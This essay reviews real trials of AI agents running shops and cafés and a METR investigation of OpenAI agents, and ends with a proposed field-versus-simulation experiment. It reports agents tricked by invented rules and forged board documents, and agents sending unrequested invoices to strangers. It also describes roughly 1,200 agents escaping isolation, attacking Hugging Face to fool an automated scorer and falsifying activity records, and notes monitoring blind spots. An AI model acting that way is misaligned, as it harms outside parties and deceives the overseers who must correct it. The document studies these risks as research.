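Tests in real businesses remove some of these doubts, though the first such business was also partly simulated. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In the prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told the agent that it was "the owner of a vending machine", that it should generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

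The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. It also wrote emails to wholesalers, but its email tool sent no real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the shop had no independent supplier to trap.

It was also bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent didn't accept and said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the staff discount, given that almost all the customers were staff, the agent announced it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is discouraging for the selection view, because the agent had feedback and a place to store it but still repeated the mistake.

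Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash set targets for the shopkeeper and decided its financial requests. Loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the second phase, so the comparison can't show what difference an orchestrator made.

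Anthropic gives more credit to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. These resemble the routines that Nelson and Winter described, but people wrote them into the instructions, so they aren't evidence that a company of agents can select good routines by itself.

The second phase also shows that agents may obey a law only after somebody mentions it. The agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, but dropped the plan when an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

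### The newsroom and Andon's other shops

In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let nearly 70 of its journalists talk to the agent during a three-week trial of the system. Joanna Stern describes the result in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. After one journalist cited an invented company rule, the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and its losses passed $1,000.

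Anthropic then installed a newer model and the AI chief executive. That worked until a journalist forged board documents suspending the chief executive's powers. The chief executive accepted the documents, and everything was free again. In this case, the customers gained control over the firm. The model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, and Anthropic and Andon Labs said it might also have lost track of its goals as its context filled up.

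Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users, has the most direct evidence about power-seeking. It finds none beyond what normal business growth would involve. The agents tried to win customers and enter new markets, but none resisted maintenance or shutdown. At one site, two agents worked under an AI chief executive for months, and neither tried to overrule or bypass it. The chief executive talked of an "empire" but did not act on that talk.

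This is reassuring about obvious attempts by single agents, but it is weaker evidence about unplanned strategies. The software that monitored the agents in real time read only a small window of messages at once and was instructed to look for clear misbehaviour. Andon Labs also had a model read longer stretches afterwards, again to look for signs of misbehaviour. A series of reasonable orders that slowly made a supplier dependent might not have looked like misbehaviour in either the small windows or the longer stretches.

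By 2026, Andon Labs also had agents running radio stations, a café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco. The store and café agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Petersson said both businesses were doing poorly. Under Gemini, the café lost 6,000 in a few months (he didn't name the currency). It seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but the comparison wasn't fair because Gemini was running it during the publicity around its opening.

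Two of the mistakes are relevant to the dispute between the planner and selection views. GPT-5.5 concluded that the café's opening hours were the best possible because it made no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. Selection can only favour what a firm has tried, so a company that never varies its orders won't discover that large ones bring concessions. The radio agents spent money almost as soon as they earned it, and firms that did the same would be unlikely to pay the retooling fee in the harder version of the mixer market.

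### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave the agents much more freedom. Each of the seven models had its own computer, an email address, a way to take payments and a bank account with $300. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now", and the agents had 72 hours.

None of the agents earned anything from a customer. Together they sent 2,797 emails, spent about $360 and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Running the models cost the operators around $2,800. Most of the agents chose to sleep for much of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row.

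Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of people's software. After hitting the limits on its email accounts, it sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver each invoice by email. Grok 4.5 did the same and billed $81. The operators stopped both agents when they found out, and cancelled the invoices.

Sending the invoices was a strategy the agents weren't told to use, and the invoices reached real people. Fable 5's excuse about simulated customers therefore can't fully explain misconduct by agents, although these agents may also have suspected a test. But each firm was a single agent that knew the whole goal, as in the vending test. One run per model is also too few to rank the models.

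### Why no supplier got trapped

None of these accounts describes a real business that made a supplier or rival dependent on it. The most obvious reason is the agents' incompetence. An agent that sells below cost, like the one in Andon Labs' report that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, can't offer anyone a reliable partnership. Many of the trials also used models far weaker than those of late 2026. But incompetence didn't stop Fable 5 from planning to control a rival's supplies in the vending simulation.

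Human customers also interfered with the agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Petersson considers this the main reason the agents did worse in the real shop. At Andon's sites, people tried to trick the agents several times a day. These customers were unusual because many worked for AI companies and enjoyed finding weaknesses. A typical business would face fewer tricks, though the stakes might be higher.

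Andon Labs kept the businesses running by ordering goods, restocking machines and sometimes talking agents out of disastrous promotions. But a person also had to approve purchases, which could have stopped a harmful strategy before anyone noticed it. Staff and friendly customers also reminded agents of their profit goal, which could have given the agents a plan. In a test that hides the goal from the workers, one such reminder would invalidate the run.

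A fourth reason, which seems at least as important, is that the shops had little opportunity to gain power. The seven machines in Andon's report had total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. No wholesaler depends on a customer of that size. The trials are good evidence that the agents were poor shopkeepers, but they provide very little evidence of what competent agents would do in a firm that mattered to its suppliers.

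### Twelve hundred agents without a company

Agents have coordinated on a much larger scale outside business. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on separate computer-security exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

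Nobody had assigned the agents' joint project. OpenAI had given them separate exercises, and many agents received impossible ones by mistake, so they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. That search led to the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

One agent became an important leader. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% to 5% as other coordinators emerged. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that came from it, directly or through others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agent that started the message board handed its work to this leader, which had the same exercise but a larger budget. A designer who wants a company without leaders should therefore give the workers equal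 budgets and neutral names.

The agents gained power in the sense used for the mixer firm. They obtained information and computing resources, and some falsified parts of their own activity records, which made them harder to correct. But much of this was planned. The leading agent compared several ways to fool the scorer and assigned other agents to work on each. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gain information for the group, often after another agent had recruited them to do so. According to the planner view, accepting a loss now for a shared gain later requires a planner, so the incident gives that view some support.

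Unlike a company, the group had no owners, product or customers, and it lost most of its members when their runs ended after a few days. The agents also had nearly the same goal, which was to pass their exercises. The mixer firm's workers have different targets, so it is harder for them to find a common cause.

The incident is also relevant to simulation awareness, because the agents knew they were taking a test but the company they attacked was real. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the others. Even when an agent believes it is being tested, its actions can have consequences outside the test.

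METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only the period that OpenAI chose. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". A single incident also can't show how often such coordination would happen.

### The same firm in the laboratory and the field

The real trials and the simulations differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better approach is to run the same firm in both and use the simulation to predict the real result before it happens. No published study seems to have done this. Andon's copied radio station comes closest, but it repeated an incident that had already occurred.

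The divided vending business would suit this design. Its four agents could run a machine in each of six office buildings, next to one run by a human operator who has agreed to take part.

1. The firm trades for a month at all six sites, and the researcher saves every message, price and delivery.
2. On a date fixed in advance, the researcher copies each site and runs 40 simulated continuations of the next two months. The real machines keep trading, with the same models, prompts and tools.
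3. The researcher publishes the predictions before any of the two months' real results come in. They include the chance that each human operator will end up buying more than a third of their drinks from the firm, as well as ordinary results such as prices, refunds and empty slots.
4. After two months, the researcher compares the predictions with what happened.

For yes/no results, the Brier score measures how good the predictions were:

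$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. The simulation should also beat a simple forecast, such as assuming that the next two months will look like the last one.

Six sites are too few to test a prediction about a rare strategy. Suppose the simulation correctly predicts that each operator has a 30% chance of becoming dependent. If the sites are independent, there is still a 12% chance that none will. Ordinary results, such as prices and shortages, help because there are more of them, and a simulation that gets them badly wrong probably can't predict power either.

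The researcher also can't let the firm do real damage. They could reasonably step in when an operator buys half of their stock from the firm, and have a person review contracts and unusual messages. The same rules should apply to the simulated firm, and the researcher should count blocked attempts separately for both firms. Otherwise the real firm may look safer than the simulated one only because somebody stopped it.

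If the results differ, the researcher can give the real customers' messages to the agents in the simulation. If these agents then act like those in the real shop, the simulated customers caused the difference. If they don't, the researcher can substitute the other operator's real offers or the real delivery delays, one at a time, until the results match or nothing is left to substitute.
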